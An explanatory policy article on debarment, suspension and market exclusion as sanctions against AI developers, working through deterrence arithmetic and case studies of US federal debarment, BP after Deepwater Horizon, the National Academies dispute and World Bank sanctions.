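# Debarment and exclusion as enforcement tools against AI developers

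## What exclusion is and how it differs from a fine

Exclusion is an enforcement measure that shuts a firm, a product or a named person out of public contracts, research programmes, supplies or a market. A fine takes money but leaves the offender in business on the same terms as before, whereas exclusion takes away an opportunity and whatever the offender would have earned or done with it. Procurement offices, development banks, drug regulators and export-control agencies have used such measures for years. More recently, governments have applied them to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

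Much of the vocabulary comes from government purchasing. Debarment is exclusion for a fixed period, or permanently, after a finding against the firm. Suspension is temporary and lasts until an investigation or proceeding ends, or until the firm fixes a problem. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, provides for both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, an agency can debar a contractor after a criminal conviction, a civil judgment, or a finding by its own officials that the contractor committed a listed offence. It can suspend a contractor on suspicion or indictment. Officials with good grounds to exclude a firm may decline to do so, or may sign an administrative agreement, a settlement that keeps or restores the firm's eligibility for contracts in return for monitored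 reforms. The test they apply is present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the firm now.

Development banks also use conditional release and cross-debarment. Conditional release ends a debarment only when the firm has met set conditions, such as running a working compliance programme. In cross-debarment, one institution recognises a debarment that another has imposed.

### What the offender loses, and who the offender is

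A ban on public contracts stops a firm from selling to the state but leaves it free to sell to everyone else. How much the ban hurts the firm depends on how much of its profit comes from government work. A related US measure, the supply chain risk designation, allows an agency to keep a supplier's technology out of its systems on national-security grounds.

In research, exclusion may mean losing grant money or permission to take part. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can disqualify a clinical investigator, which bars that person from receiving experimental products for testing.

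Exclusion from supplies denies a firm something it needs to make its product, which for AI would most obviously be computer chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, so that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky models. The threat of withholding chips would have little effect on a firm that could buy them elsewhere.

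Exclusion from a market is the broadest form because it cuts off every customer there, but a regulator can confine an exclusion to a single product. *Position* (2025) argues that AI laboratories should have to release small "analog" versions of their large models. Its listed penalties for refusing include fines scaled to the model's impact and a temporary suspension of future model releases. A suspension limited to future releases would leave the developer's existing products on sale.

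Orders against named people address a different problem, which is that a penalty on the firm, however large, can fail to deter the person who makes the decision. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) set out this problem for corporate crime in general. Suppose an offence carries a 40% risk of detection, enough to deter the company. A middle manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may commit the offence anyway, because the company's conviction would affect the manager only indirectly. *Battle for our Souls* (2023), which bases its theory of deterrence on psychological evidence, likewise concludes that the law needs both individual liability and corporate liability that removes the company's expected profit.

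### Three aims

A regulator may exclude a firm to deter others (and the firm itself, later on), to incapacitate it, or to protect a buyer.

Incapacitation prevents harm by removing the ability to cause it, whereas deterrence discourages harm by threat. Prison is the usual example, but Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, also mention drivers who lose their licences and businesses that lose the right to operate in certain markets. Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, argues that incapacitation can apply to companies too, though lawyers have often assumed it cannot because companies cannot be imprisoned. He argues that several sanctions companies already face make better sense as incapacitation than as deterrence, and that courts can impose and monitor a clear prohibition more easily than a complex programme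 of internal reform.

The official purpose of exclusion in US procurement is to protect the buyer. Under *Subpart 9.4* of the FAR, agencies may debar or suspend a firm to protect the government, but "not for purposes of punishment". The agency is acting as a customer that wants reliable suppliers, which helps explain why an administrative agreement is an acceptable outcome, because the buyer is safe if the reforms work. But the same agreement weakens deterrence, since other firms learn that a violation may end in supervised reform and continued business. Polinsky and Shavell make the equivalent point about settlements generally, which dilute deterrence because offenders accept them only when they expect to be better off.

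Deterrence also depends more than incapacitation on the probability of enforcement. A threat that officials seldom carry out deters few firms, but removing one dangerous firm prevents that firm's harm even if nineteen others go unnoticed and undeterred. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* reaches this conclusion for imprisonment: incapacitation can bring benefits however low the probability of sanctions, while deterrence may need a high probability and therefore expensive policing. By the same reasoning, an incapacitating order should last as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of keeping the offender out. A suspension that ends when the developer repairs a fault fits this rule well. But if the repair takes two days, the firm loses only two days' income, which is too little to deter its competitors.

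Contract debarment has the opposite weakness, because the agency stops using the product while everyone else continues to. Even a market ban may fail to incapacitate an AI developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that thieves may steal a model before its release and that developers use models internally, so harm can begin before the public has any access. A market ban would not prevent that harm, but cutting off the developer's supply of chips might, at least for models it has not yet trained.

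### The deterrence condition

A firm that weighs costs against benefits will refrain from a violation when

p × S > G

where p is the probability that the firm actually suffers the sanction, S is what the sanction would cost it, and G is its gain from the violation. The product p × S is the expected cost. The probability covers more than detection: someone must discover the violation, prove it, and be willing to impose the penalty.

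Polinsky and Shavell present a slightly different rule, dating back to Jeremy Bentham, that sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the expected fine equals the harm. With harm of $1 billion and a 25% chance of detection, the fine would be $4 billion. A firm would still break the rule whenever its gain exceeded $1 billion, which is efficient in their framework. A regulator who wants every developer to run a safety test, without exception, must base the sanction on the developer's gain instead, and the condition above gives the minimum loss the sanction must impose.

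Real managers do not calculate so neatly. Coffee cites experiments in which business people took larger risks when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone, and he notes that nobody knows the true detection rate for corporate crime. Managers respond to the probability of detection they perceive, and they may well underestimate it.

### Where fines run out

Economists generally prefer fines to harsher penalties because a fine transfers money and destroys little, while prison costs the state money and takes years from the prisoner's life. Polinsky and Shavell therefore advise using fines up to the limit of the offender's wealth before turning to prison. The same argument applies to exclusion, which deprives customers of a product they wanted and may put staff out of work. By this reasoning, exclusion should be used only when a fine cannot be large enough.

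One such case is a statutory cap below G divided by p, since no lawful fine can then satisfy the deterrence condition. The other is a firm that cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. Such a party takes too little care, and may enter a dangerous business that it would have avoided if it expected to pay in full. Coffee called the corporate version the "deterrence trap". If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of being caught, the necessary fine is $12.5 million, which is more than the company has.

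Whether AI developers are in this position depends on the firm and the size of the liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb it. Many AI start-ups could not, although OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors. These judgments date quickly because the start-ups' finances are volatile. OpenAI's annual revenue, for example, grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024.

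The same work describes inability to pay as a lesser problem than the race for market share. It argues that the heads of OpenAI or xAI probably wouldn't act much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. It also criticises the standard model for counting only a firm's current assets and ignoring its future profits. A young company may own little that a court could seize but expect enormous earnings, which exclusion would reduce. If its managers care most about staying ahead of rivals, they may worry more about losing months in the market than about losing cash.

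### An invented example

Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. It has a 25% chance of being sanctioned. It makes a profit of $100 million a year from government contracts and $1 billion a month from a large national market. The table compares three sanctions at the 25% chance and at a lower chance of 10%.

| Sanction | Cost to the firm if imposed | Expected cost at 25% | Expected cost at 10% |
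|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $800 million | $800 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| Three years without government contracts | $300 million | $75 million | $30 million |
| One month out of the market | $1 billion | $250 million | $100 million |

If the chance of being fined is 25%, an $800 million fine has an expected cost of $200 million, which only matches the developer's gain from skipping the test, so only a larger fine would deter. If the law caps fines at $500 million, the expected cost is at most $125 million, and the developer would skip the test.

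Losing the contracts has an expected cost of $75 million, which is far too little to deter the developer. The government would have to exclude it for more than eight years, and longer still if the firm gives less weight to distant losses. *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) reaches a similar result for corruption in procurement. In its model, debarment can deter corruption in markets with little competition, provided that firms value future public contracts and run a real risk of detection, but it makes little difference where competition is strong. In the experiment reported in *Debarment and collusion in procurement auctions* (Cerrone, Hermstruewer and Robalo, 2021), excluding colluding bidders reduced collusion compared with a market without sanctions, and longer exclusions deterred more. The experiment was about bid-rigging, so it supports the general mechanism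 but gives no estimate for AI safety rules.

A one-month ban from the market has an expected cost of $250 million, only $50 million more than the developer would gain by skipping the test, so it runs the test. The ban deters only while the chance of suffering it stays above 20%, and officials may be less likely to impose it because it is so severe. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $100 million, half the gain, and the ban no longer deters. A ban of more than two months would deter again, but only if officials were no more reluctant to order it than a one-month ban.

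There is good reason to expect officials to be reluctant to impose a penalty as severe as exclusion. Coffee called the tendency of judges and juries to avoid severe penalties "nullification", and cited American antitrust law as evidence. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum corporate fine was $50,000 per count, the Justice Department asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases it won. Judges could see that a heavy fine would hurt innocent shareholders, workers and customers. In 2012 the Corporate Crime Reporter attributed the rarity of debarment in US foreign-bribery cases to similar concerns about job losses and the government's dependence on a few large suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds a reason particular to risk regulation, which is that regulators find it hard to justify stringent penalties for an isolated failure because no system of governance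 can prevent every failure. Regulators might see a single skipped test as an isolated failure of this kind.

Wrongful sanctions also weaken the threat. A developer compares the expected cost of breaking the rule with the expected cost of keeping it, and Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful sanctions reduce the difference. Suppose a developer that ran the test still faced a 5% chance of a mistaken one-month ban. Complying would then have an expected cost of $50 million. Skipping the test would add only $200 million to that, which equals what the developer would gain by skipping it, so the ban would no longer give it a reason to comply.

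A regulator can also combine measures. A $500 million fine plus three years without contracts costs the developer $800 million, which matches the gain at 25%, so any further loss makes the cost exceed the gain. The combination might meet less resistance than closing a market for a month, but it requires two decisions, possibly by two agencies, and each may hesitate.

### The 2023 proposal to deny market access

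In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues brought exclusion into the discussion of frontier AI by describing a supervisory authority that could publicise violations, impose fines and, after particularly egregious non-compliance and harm, "deny market access". Their example was a company that violated mandatory standards and the regulator's explicit instructions by repeatedly releasing models that significantly helped cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars in damage. If the law required a licence, the authority could revoke it. They noted that exclusion does not depend on licensing, and cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lets the US securities regulator bar individuals from serving as directors or executives of listed companies.

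Few of the public bodies that test AI models have since acquired powers of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that eleven jurisdictions in its sample have an evaluation body. Only the European AI Office can act on its findings; the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada, Japan and elsewhere have no enforcement powers.

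## BP and suspension from US federal contracts

The US government already has a working system for excluding companies that sell to it, and this system covers AI companies. Subpart 9.4 of the FAR governs contracts, and a parallel rule governs grants, loans and other federal assistance. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) is a final rule that brought the two procedures closer together when it took effect on 17 January 2025, though they still differ in detail.

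### From referral to public list

Agencies exclude firms through a suspending and debarring official, who normally waits for a referral. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC), which coordinates the agencies and reports to Congress, says referrals come from contracting staff, law enforcement, firms reporting themselves and members of the public with evidence. If several agencies have an interest in the firm, they agree on one to lead. The official can decline a referral but rarely does. In fiscal year 2023, agencies received 2,018 referrals and declined 56. The official can also send a pre-notice letter, which describes the alleged misconduct and invites the firm to respond before any exclusion begins.

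An official can suspend the firm or propose to debar it. Suspension requires adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need for action. Debarment requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely happened than not. Under the FAR, a notice of proposed debarment, like a suspension, excludes the firm from new federal contracts immediately, so the firm is already excluded when it contests the action. It has 30 days to reply, in writing or in person. If the reply raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or an indictment, the firm can generally obtain a fact-finding hearing. The agency's own official then decides, and a court becomes involved only if the firm sues.

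The agency also enters the exclusion in the System for Award Management (SAM), a public database that contracting officers check before awarding a contract. The exclusion then applies across the executive branch, to grants as well as contracts. Agencies may let the firm's existing contracts continue, but they generally may not extend them or add new work.

Debarment should generally last no more than three years. If nobody has started legal proceedings, a suspension must end after 12 months, or after 18 if the Justice Department asks for more time. The head of an agency can still do business with an excluded firm if there is a compelling reason. This exception matters most for firms that are too important to exclude.

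In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole FAR, issuing model text that agencies could use in place of the existing regulation. *Suspension And Debarment* (Robbins and Nguyen, 2025), by two former debarring officials who now advise contractors, found no major changes to Subpart 9.4. Robbins and Nguyen were more concerned about Subpart 9.1, under which the contracting officer for each purchase judges whether the bidder is responsible. The new wording puts the burden on the bidder, and the officer must rule against any bidder that gives no "clear indication of responsibility". They concede that this may not be a change of policy, but they see a greater risk of de facto debarment, in which a firm repeatedly loses contracts without the notice and hearing that a formal debarment requires. The edition of *Subpart 9.4* in force from 13 March 2026 keeps the existing structure, with separate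 causes for debarment and suspension and a public listing even for firms that an agency has only proposed to debar.

### Present responsibility and deterrence

Under the test of present responsibility, a past offence is evidence that a firm may be untrustworthy in future. The firm can answer that evidence by showing that it has changed, for instance by dismissing the managers involved, installing new controls or paying for an outside monitor. An administrative agreement makes such promises binding, and the agency publishes it in SAM. The official has full discretion over whether to enter into one. Even after debarment, the official can shorten or end the exclusion if, for instance, a court reverses the conviction or the company has a genuine change of ownership or management.

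Because the FAR rules out punishment as a purpose, an agency cannot justify an exclusion, or its length, by the lesson it would teach other firms, and an official who tried would hand the excluded firm a ground for appeal. (The World Bank, by comparison, openly uses debarment to deter.)

The developer in the earlier example, which gained $200 million by skipping a safety test, could run the test after receiving the notice, replace the executive responsible and hire an auditor. It would then have a strong case for readmission, perhaps within months, and would keep the $200 million. The procedure does not require the loss from exclusion to exceed that gain.

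Debarment still has some deterrent effect as a by-product. Robbins and Nguyen report that companies now approach debarment offices before receiving any notice and describe improvements to their compliance programmes to avoid exclusion. The threat of exclusion therefore gives companies a reason to fix a fault once officials are likely to find it, but a weaker reason not to commit the first offence.

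### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

The US government had already punished two subsidiaries of the oil company BP when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. The *Administrative Agreement* (2014), BP's settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes both cases. In 2007 BP's Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Water Act over two oil spills, at a cost of $20 million in fines, restitution and community service payments. In 2009 the subsidiary that owned the Texas City refinery pleaded guilty over an explosion there in March 2005 and accepted a $50 million fine. According to the EPA, ruptured pipes also caused major fires at the refinery in March 2004 and July 2005.

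Both convictions also triggered a narrow form of exclusion. Under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, a company convicted of certain offences cannot perform federal contracts at the facility where the violation occurred until the EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem. The EPA calls this "statutory disqualification". It is automatic, whereas suspension and debarment under the FAR are discretionary. It did not prevent the rest of BP from bidding for contracts.

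Both subsidiaries were still on probation on 20 April 2010, when the Macondo well blew out beneath the rig, killing 11 workers and releasing oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A different subsidiary, BP Exploration and Production, later pleaded guilty. Fines, probation and bans confined to single sites had not prevented a disaster elsewhere in the group, which is an argument for an exclusion that reaches the parent company.

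The EPA led the exclusion case on behalf of the whole government. The agreement gives these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2012 | BP presents its case for present responsibility to the EPA's debarring official |
| 15 November 2012 | Prosecutors charge BP Exploration and Production and file its plea agreement |
| 23 November 2012 | EPA staff recommend suspension |
| 28 November 2012 | The official suspends the parent company and most of the affiliates under review |
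| 29 January 2013 | A court convicts BP Exploration and Production on 14 counts, including 11 of seaman's manslaughter |
| 1 February 2013 | The EPA notifies that subsidiary of its statutory disqualification |
| 15 February 2013 | BP files its opposition |
| 19 July 2013 | The official continues the suspensions |
| 12 August 2013 | BP sues the EPA |
| 26 November 2013 | The official proposes debarment |
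| 13 March 2014 | BP and the EPA sign the administrative agreement |

The suspension came more than two and a half years after the blowout, which is odd for a measure that requires an immediate need for action. The criminal charges seem to have prompted it, since it followed them by 13 days and rested partly on them. BP then stayed excluded for five months while the official considered its reply. A delay of years would be too long for a regulator trying to stop a dangerous AI model from spreading, and a developer would object to being excluded for months while its reply was considered.

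The EPA eventually suspended 25 BP entities, according to *BP again allowed to do business with federal government*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. PBS reported that BP could not lease more offshore oil and gas properties from the government or renew its fuel contracts with the US military. BP could keep working its existing leases.

BP's lawsuit challenged both the suspensions and the statutory disqualification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case summary, *BP Exploration & Production Inc., et al. v. Gina McCarthy, EPA Administrator*, records that the Chamber and a broad coalition filed a brief supporting BP and called the EPA's action unprecedented. BP agreed to drop the suit as part of the settlement, so the case never established how far an agency may go in excluding a corporate group for one subsidiary's crime. Settling let the EPA avoid a judgment that might have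 narrowed its powers, and let BP regain its eligibility just before the Interior Department was due to offer more than 40 million acres of the Gulf for lease.

### What BP agreed to, and what it lost

The administrative agreement ran for five years, with the parent company as guarantor for its subsidiaries. BP had to hire an independent auditor acceptable to the EPA to report on its compliance each year. The agreement also built on a court order on deepwater drilling and process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) from the criminal case. A process safety monitor and an outside auditor were already in place under that order, and the agreement gave the EPA access to their reports. BP Exploration and Production had to tell the EPA within ten days of discovering a probation violation. If the court revoked the probation, the company would also be in material breach of the agreement.

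The ethics terms required BP to keep a compliance department that did not report to the operating businesses, and to run a line on which staff and contractors could raise concerns anonymously at any hour. BP also had to forbid retaliation and train new US employees in its code of conduct within 90 days of hiring them. If BP disputed a recommendation that the ethics monitor made under the agreement, and 45 days of talks failed to resolve the dispute, the EPA would decide.

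Many of these terms required BP to "continue" existing practices, including its annual staff certifications, its register of gifts, and its network of compliance officers inside the business units. BP had evidently made a number of reforms before it signed. The present-responsibility test is supposed to work this way, but the agreement is therefore poor evidence of what the suspension achieved, since the reforms might equally have come from the criminal case.

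The suspension seems unlikely to have cost BP as much as its 2012 penalties. BP's criminal plea that year carried $4 billion in payments, and the company agreed to pay the US securities regulator another $525 million for misleading investors about the spill. The suspension lasted about 16 months, so it would have had to cost BP some $280 million a month in lost profit to match those penalties, even without the $20.8 billion settlement of federal and state civil claims in 2016. The lost business consisted of new leases and fuel contracts up for renewal, and an offshore lease takes years to produce any oil. Still, BP cared enough to sue the agency and then accept five years of supervision, and it was facing a possible debarment of several more years. The threat of a longer exclusion may have mattered more than the 16 months it served.

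It is harder to establish whether BP became safer. BP's report to the EPA for 2015 included the independent auditor's findings and a set of leading and lagging indicators (BP, 2016). Leading indicators track precautions, such as whether inspections happen on time, and lagging indicators count accidents and spills. These records let the EPA check whether BP was keeping its promises, but they cannot isolate the effect of the suspension, because BP was also serving a criminal probation, answering to court-ordered monitors and paying enormous sums. A few years without another blowout on the scale of Macondo would not prove much either, since such blowouts are rare even at badly run companies.

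### How often agencies exclude, and whom

The latest official figures are for fiscal year 2023. ISDC sent them to Congress on 31 December 2024, and the committee's archive page, *Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC)*, listed nothing newer in August 2026. The table compares them with the committee's figures for the last full year before the pandemic, as reported in Bradley's *Suspension and Debarment Annual Report Key Takeaways* (2021).

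| Action | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 722 | 423 |
| Proposed debarments | 1,437 | 1,165 |
| Debarments | 1,199 | 1,009 |
| Total | 3,358 | 2,597 |

These are counts of official actions, so a company that an agency suspends, proposes to debar and then debars within one year appears three times. Many entries are for individuals, often after a criminal conviction.

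David Robbins, the co-author of the 2025 analysis, has counted the excluded parties themselves for a decade, using SAM data from a selection of agencies that matter to contractors. *Suspension And Debarment*, a summary from his law firm, Jenner & Block, reports 258 exclusions in fiscal year 2025, down from 415 the year before and the lowest in the series up to then. In 2023 the official total rose by 3% while Robbins's count fell by half, according to Law360's *Suspension and Debarment*. The counts differ partly because Robbins leaves out the Department of Homeland Security, which imposed 315 of that year's 1,009 debarments.

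There is no official count of how many exclusions fall on large firms, because the committee breaks its figures down by agency, not company size. The best available evidence is Robbins (2024), *Suspension And Debarment*, which found that agencies excluded small US firms "far, far more frequently" than large ones. Robbins sorted the firms himself, generally treating a company as small if it had fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue under $10 million, and he calls the exercise "more art than science". The difference does not prove favouritism, because small firms are far more numerous. But a large contractor also has lawyers and compliance staff who can negotiate before an agency sends a notice. Agencies signed only 47 administrative agreements in 2023, a drop of more than 70% in two years, though these figures may not capture the informal talks that Robbins and Nguyen describe. A frontier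 developer would probably enter such talks long before it faced a ban.

Since late 2025 some agencies have used exclusion on a much larger scale. McAdams, Elling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*, report that the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota on suspicion of fraud at the end of 2025. A few weeks later it suspended more than 1,000 firms from a contracting programme for disadvantaged small businesses. These figures cover borrowers and a single programme, so they are not directly comparable with the government-wide totals. Robbins and Nguyen had already seen signs that the administration was using debarment to advance its wider policies, and a dispute over scientific advice soon provided a much more prominent example.

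### The National Academies and the problem of prejudgment

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the government on scientific questions. They get about 70% of their funding from the federal government, according to Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026), a commentary sharply critical of the administration.

The dispute began with a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges. The Academies produce the manual with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 27 Republican state attorneys general criticised the chapter in January 2026, and that the Center then took it down but the Academies kept it on their own website.

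The attorneys general then turned to the administration. In a letter of 11 March, the Nebraska Attorney General argued that the Academies met the legal standard for suspension, alleged that undisclosed conflicts of interest violated the terms of a National Science Foundation grant, and objected that the chapter was still online. The manual's authors rejected the criticism that month in an open letter quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). They called the peer review "extensive and rigorous" and described the campaign as a challenge to the independence of the courts. In May, 11 Republican lawmakers urged the White House to investigate whether the Academies should lose their eligibility for federal funding.

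On 19 July President Trump himself ordered officials, in a social media post, to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, and called their editions of the judges' manual "fraudulent, biased, and misleading". Three days earlier the Academies had published a separate report on how far scientists can attribute extreme weather to climate change. *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment. Here's what it is* (Clark and Harvey, 2026) described the post as an order to open an investigation. The dispute was still unresolved on 29 September, when Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) covered it as a continuing test of the debarment system.

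Political hostility does not by itself make a referral improper. The Nebraska letter named a grant, an alleged breach and a legal standard, and an official could test each claim against the evidence. The president's post is harder to reconcile with the procedure because it declared fraud before any official had heard the Academies' reply. The officials who would decide the case also work for him. Robbins told Federal News Network that matters become complicated "when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion".

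Either decision by the official is then open to suspicion. If the agency excludes the Academies, they can argue in court that it had decided in advance, and if it clears them, the official has contradicted the president. Jenner & Block's *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* reports that Robbins and his colleague Ashley Callen have advised organisations in this position to start building a defensive record immediately, for use with the agency and in any later lawsuit.

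Prejudging a case also weakens deterrence, much as wrongful sanctions do. If an AI developer expected its contracts to depend on its standing with the White House, it would gain less from running an expensive test and more from staying on good terms with the president.

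## The World Bank's debarment of firms

The World Bank, unlike US agencies, excludes firms partly to deter others. It finances public projects in developing countries, where the borrowing governments hire contractors to build roads, bridges and power lines. If a contractor bribes an official or forges a certificate, the Bank cannot prosecute anyone, but it can pass its evidence to national authorities. It did so 22 or 23 times a year in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, according to *Sanctionable Practices at the World Bank*, an article by Diamant, Sullivan and Smith, lawyers who defend firms in Bank investigations. A government may not want to act on the evidence, however, particularly if its own officials took the bribe.

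The Bank controls who gets paid from its loans. Its founding articles require it to make sure that borrowers spend the money only on the agreed purpose. But for its first fifty years, it had no system for excluding corrupt contractors. Dubois, Fielder and colleagues (2018), in *The World Bank's Sanctions System*, recall that in the late 1990s several rich countries still let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. Development lenders had also regarded corruption as a political matter that they were not allowed to address. The sanctions system dates from 1996, the year the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a cancer. The first cases, against seven companies and two individuals, followed in 1999.

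The World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) give exclusion three purposes: keeping corrupt firms away from the Bank's money, deterring misconduct by penalizing it, and reforming the offender. The Bank borrowed much of its procedure from US debarment, but Seatzu (2025) explains in *World Bank* that the Bank addresses past misconduct whatever the firm's current status, so it does not apply the test of present responsibility.

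### From complaint to public list

The Bank can sanction a firm for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstructing an investigation. Its investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, submit their evidence to the Suspension and Debarment Officer, a member of the Bank's staff, who considers whether the firm more likely than not committed the offence. If the evidence meets that standard, the officer sends the firm a notice that sets out the allegations and recommends a sanction. According to the World Bank's *Exclusion System Summary* (2021), the firm is then automatically suspended if the recommended debarment is longer than six months.

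The firm can reply to the officer in writing. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* records 195 such replies between fiscal years 2007 and 2025, of which 44 led the officer to reduce the recommended sanction or close the case. A firm that does not appeal receives the recommended sanction. If the firm appeals, the Sanctions Board examines the whole case afresh and makes a final decision. Over the past decade, an appeal took about ten months on average, or eleven with a hearing.

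All seven members of the Sanctions Board come from outside the Bank, which gives a firm better protection against a prejudged decision than the National Academies have in the United States. But a suspended firm loses business while it waits for a decision. In fiscal year 2025 the Board decided two cases and cleared all three respondents. By the time a suspended firm is cleared, it may have missed most of a year's tenders. Since November 2023 the Bank has also been able to withhold some sensitive evidence from an accused firm if the firm can still defend itself meaningfully, as Hogan Lovells' *World Bank Group updates sanctions framework for first time* explains.

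A firm can also settle with the investigators, in which case the officer checks the terms against the guidelines. The Bank publishes a list of all debarred firms, which borrowers must check before awarding a contract. Existing contracts can continue. The Bank has no equivalent of the US exception for compelling reasons, so a borrower cannot use Bank money to hire a debarred firm.

The latest annual figures cover fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 June 2025. In August 2026, the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* page listed that year's report as the newest. The table combines the Bank's lists with figures from *The World Bank Group* (2026), a summary of the report by the law firm Mayer Brown.

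| Stage | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 4,268 |
| Complaints that investigators could act on | 371 |
| Investigations of outside parties opened | 65 |
| Cases reviewed by the officer | 20 |
| Settlements reviewed by the officer | 19 |
| Firms and individuals temporarily suspended | 18 |
| Firms and individuals debarred | 28 |
| Firms and individuals sanctioned but left eligible | 4 |
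| Sanctioned parties released | 18 |

The Bank opened about one investigation for every six complaints it could act on, and sanctioned 32 parties. Those sanctions mostly arose from complaints made in earlier years, so dividing one row by another gives only a rough idea of the odds. Nobody knows how many offences go unreported. Still, the figures suggest that p, the probability of being sanctioned, is low, and that the Bank needs a severe penalty to deter misconduct.

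### Minimum terms and conditions for release

The default penalty is debarment for at least three years with conditional release. To be released, the firm must serve the minimum term and satisfy the Bank's Integrity Compliance Officer that it has met conditions such as dismissing the people responsible. Reforming early does not shorten the term unless the original decision allowed for it. Under this rule, the developer in the earlier example would still lose three years of business after running its overdue safety test, whereas US officials might readmit it within months.

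Officials can choose a lighter sanction, such as a public letter of reprimand for a minor offence. Under conditional non-debarment, the firm stays eligible as long as it carries out reforms. The Bank can also debar a firm for a fixed period without conditions, for instance when the firm already has a sound compliance programme or the people responsible have left. Indefinite debarment is mostly for individuals and the companies they closely control. The Bank can order restitution only in exceptional cases.

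The guidelines suggest how far each circumstance should lengthen or shorten a debarment:

| Circumstance | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Severity, such as an elaborate scheme or senior managers' involvement | 1 to 5 years longer |
| Harm to public safety or to the project | 1 to 5 years longer |
| Interfering with the investigation | 1 to 3 years longer |
| Breaching the confidentiality of the proceedings | 1 to 3 years longer |
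| An earlier sanction from a development bank | 1 to 10 years longer |
| Minor role in the misconduct | Up to 25% shorter |
| Acting under threats or intimidation | Up to 25% shorter |
| Voluntary corrective action | Up to 50% shorter |
| Long delay since the events | Up to 50% shorter |
| Cooperation with the investigation | Up to 50% shorter |

Suppose a firm's directors organise a bribery scheme that leaves a bridge unsafe. An official might start from three years, add three for severity and two for harm, then halve the total from eight years to four because the firm confessed and handed over its records. Officials can depart from these values, and they also take into account any suspension already served.

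A discount for cooperation reduces S, the cost of the sanction, but the cooperation makes misconduct easier to prove. If the discount halves the debarment, the expected cost stays the same only if cooperation doubles the probability of a sanction. In fiscal year 2025, the Bank's minimum debarment terms ranged from 15 months to five years and five months. Of the 28 terms, 21 were below the three-year baseline, which may reflect generous discounts.

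All 28 carried conditions for release. The Bank rewrote its standards for release on 24 November 2025. *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines* (Eastwood, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first full update in 15 years. Debarred firms must now review all their bids to ensure that their statements are accurate and their disclosures complete, according to Willkie's *World Bank publishes revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines*. This requirement targets fraud, the most common offence, which was involved in 64% of the cases and settlements that the officer handled in fiscal year 2025.

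Release can take much longer than the minimum term. Mayer Brown reports that a state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific regained its eligibility in June 2025 after more than a decade under sanction. Of all the parties the Sanctions Board has sanctioned, 39% have been released. The other 61% include parties still serving their minimum terms, so not all of them have failed to reform.

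### Affiliates and cross-debarment

The World Bank presumes that a debarment covers every company the offender controls, because the offender could otherwise bid through a subsidiary. It can also extend the sanction to successors. It can include parent and sister companies only if it finds them culpable or responsible, and they can contest the finding. The Bank can also debar a firm's owner along with the firm, as it did in August 2026 with Entreprise Babati in Niger (World Bank's *Niger* announced both sanctions together). Officials may also confine a debarment to one division of a company.

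Cross-debarment then extends the exclusion to other lenders. Under a 2010 agreement, the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks enforce one another's public debarments that last more than one year and are for fraud, corruption, collusion or coercion. In fiscal year 2025 the World Bank recognised 20 debarments by other banks and notified them of 26 of its own. The Ecuadorian company Telconet, for example, lost access to World Bank projects for at least 11 years because the Inter-American Development Bank had debarred it for corruption.

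In the deterrence condition, cross-debarment increases the penalty S and leaves the probability p unchanged. A firm that earns $10 million a year from each of the five banks would lose $50 million a year instead of $10 million, although only one bank had to investigate it. The firm would lose the same $50 million if that bank debarred it by mistake.

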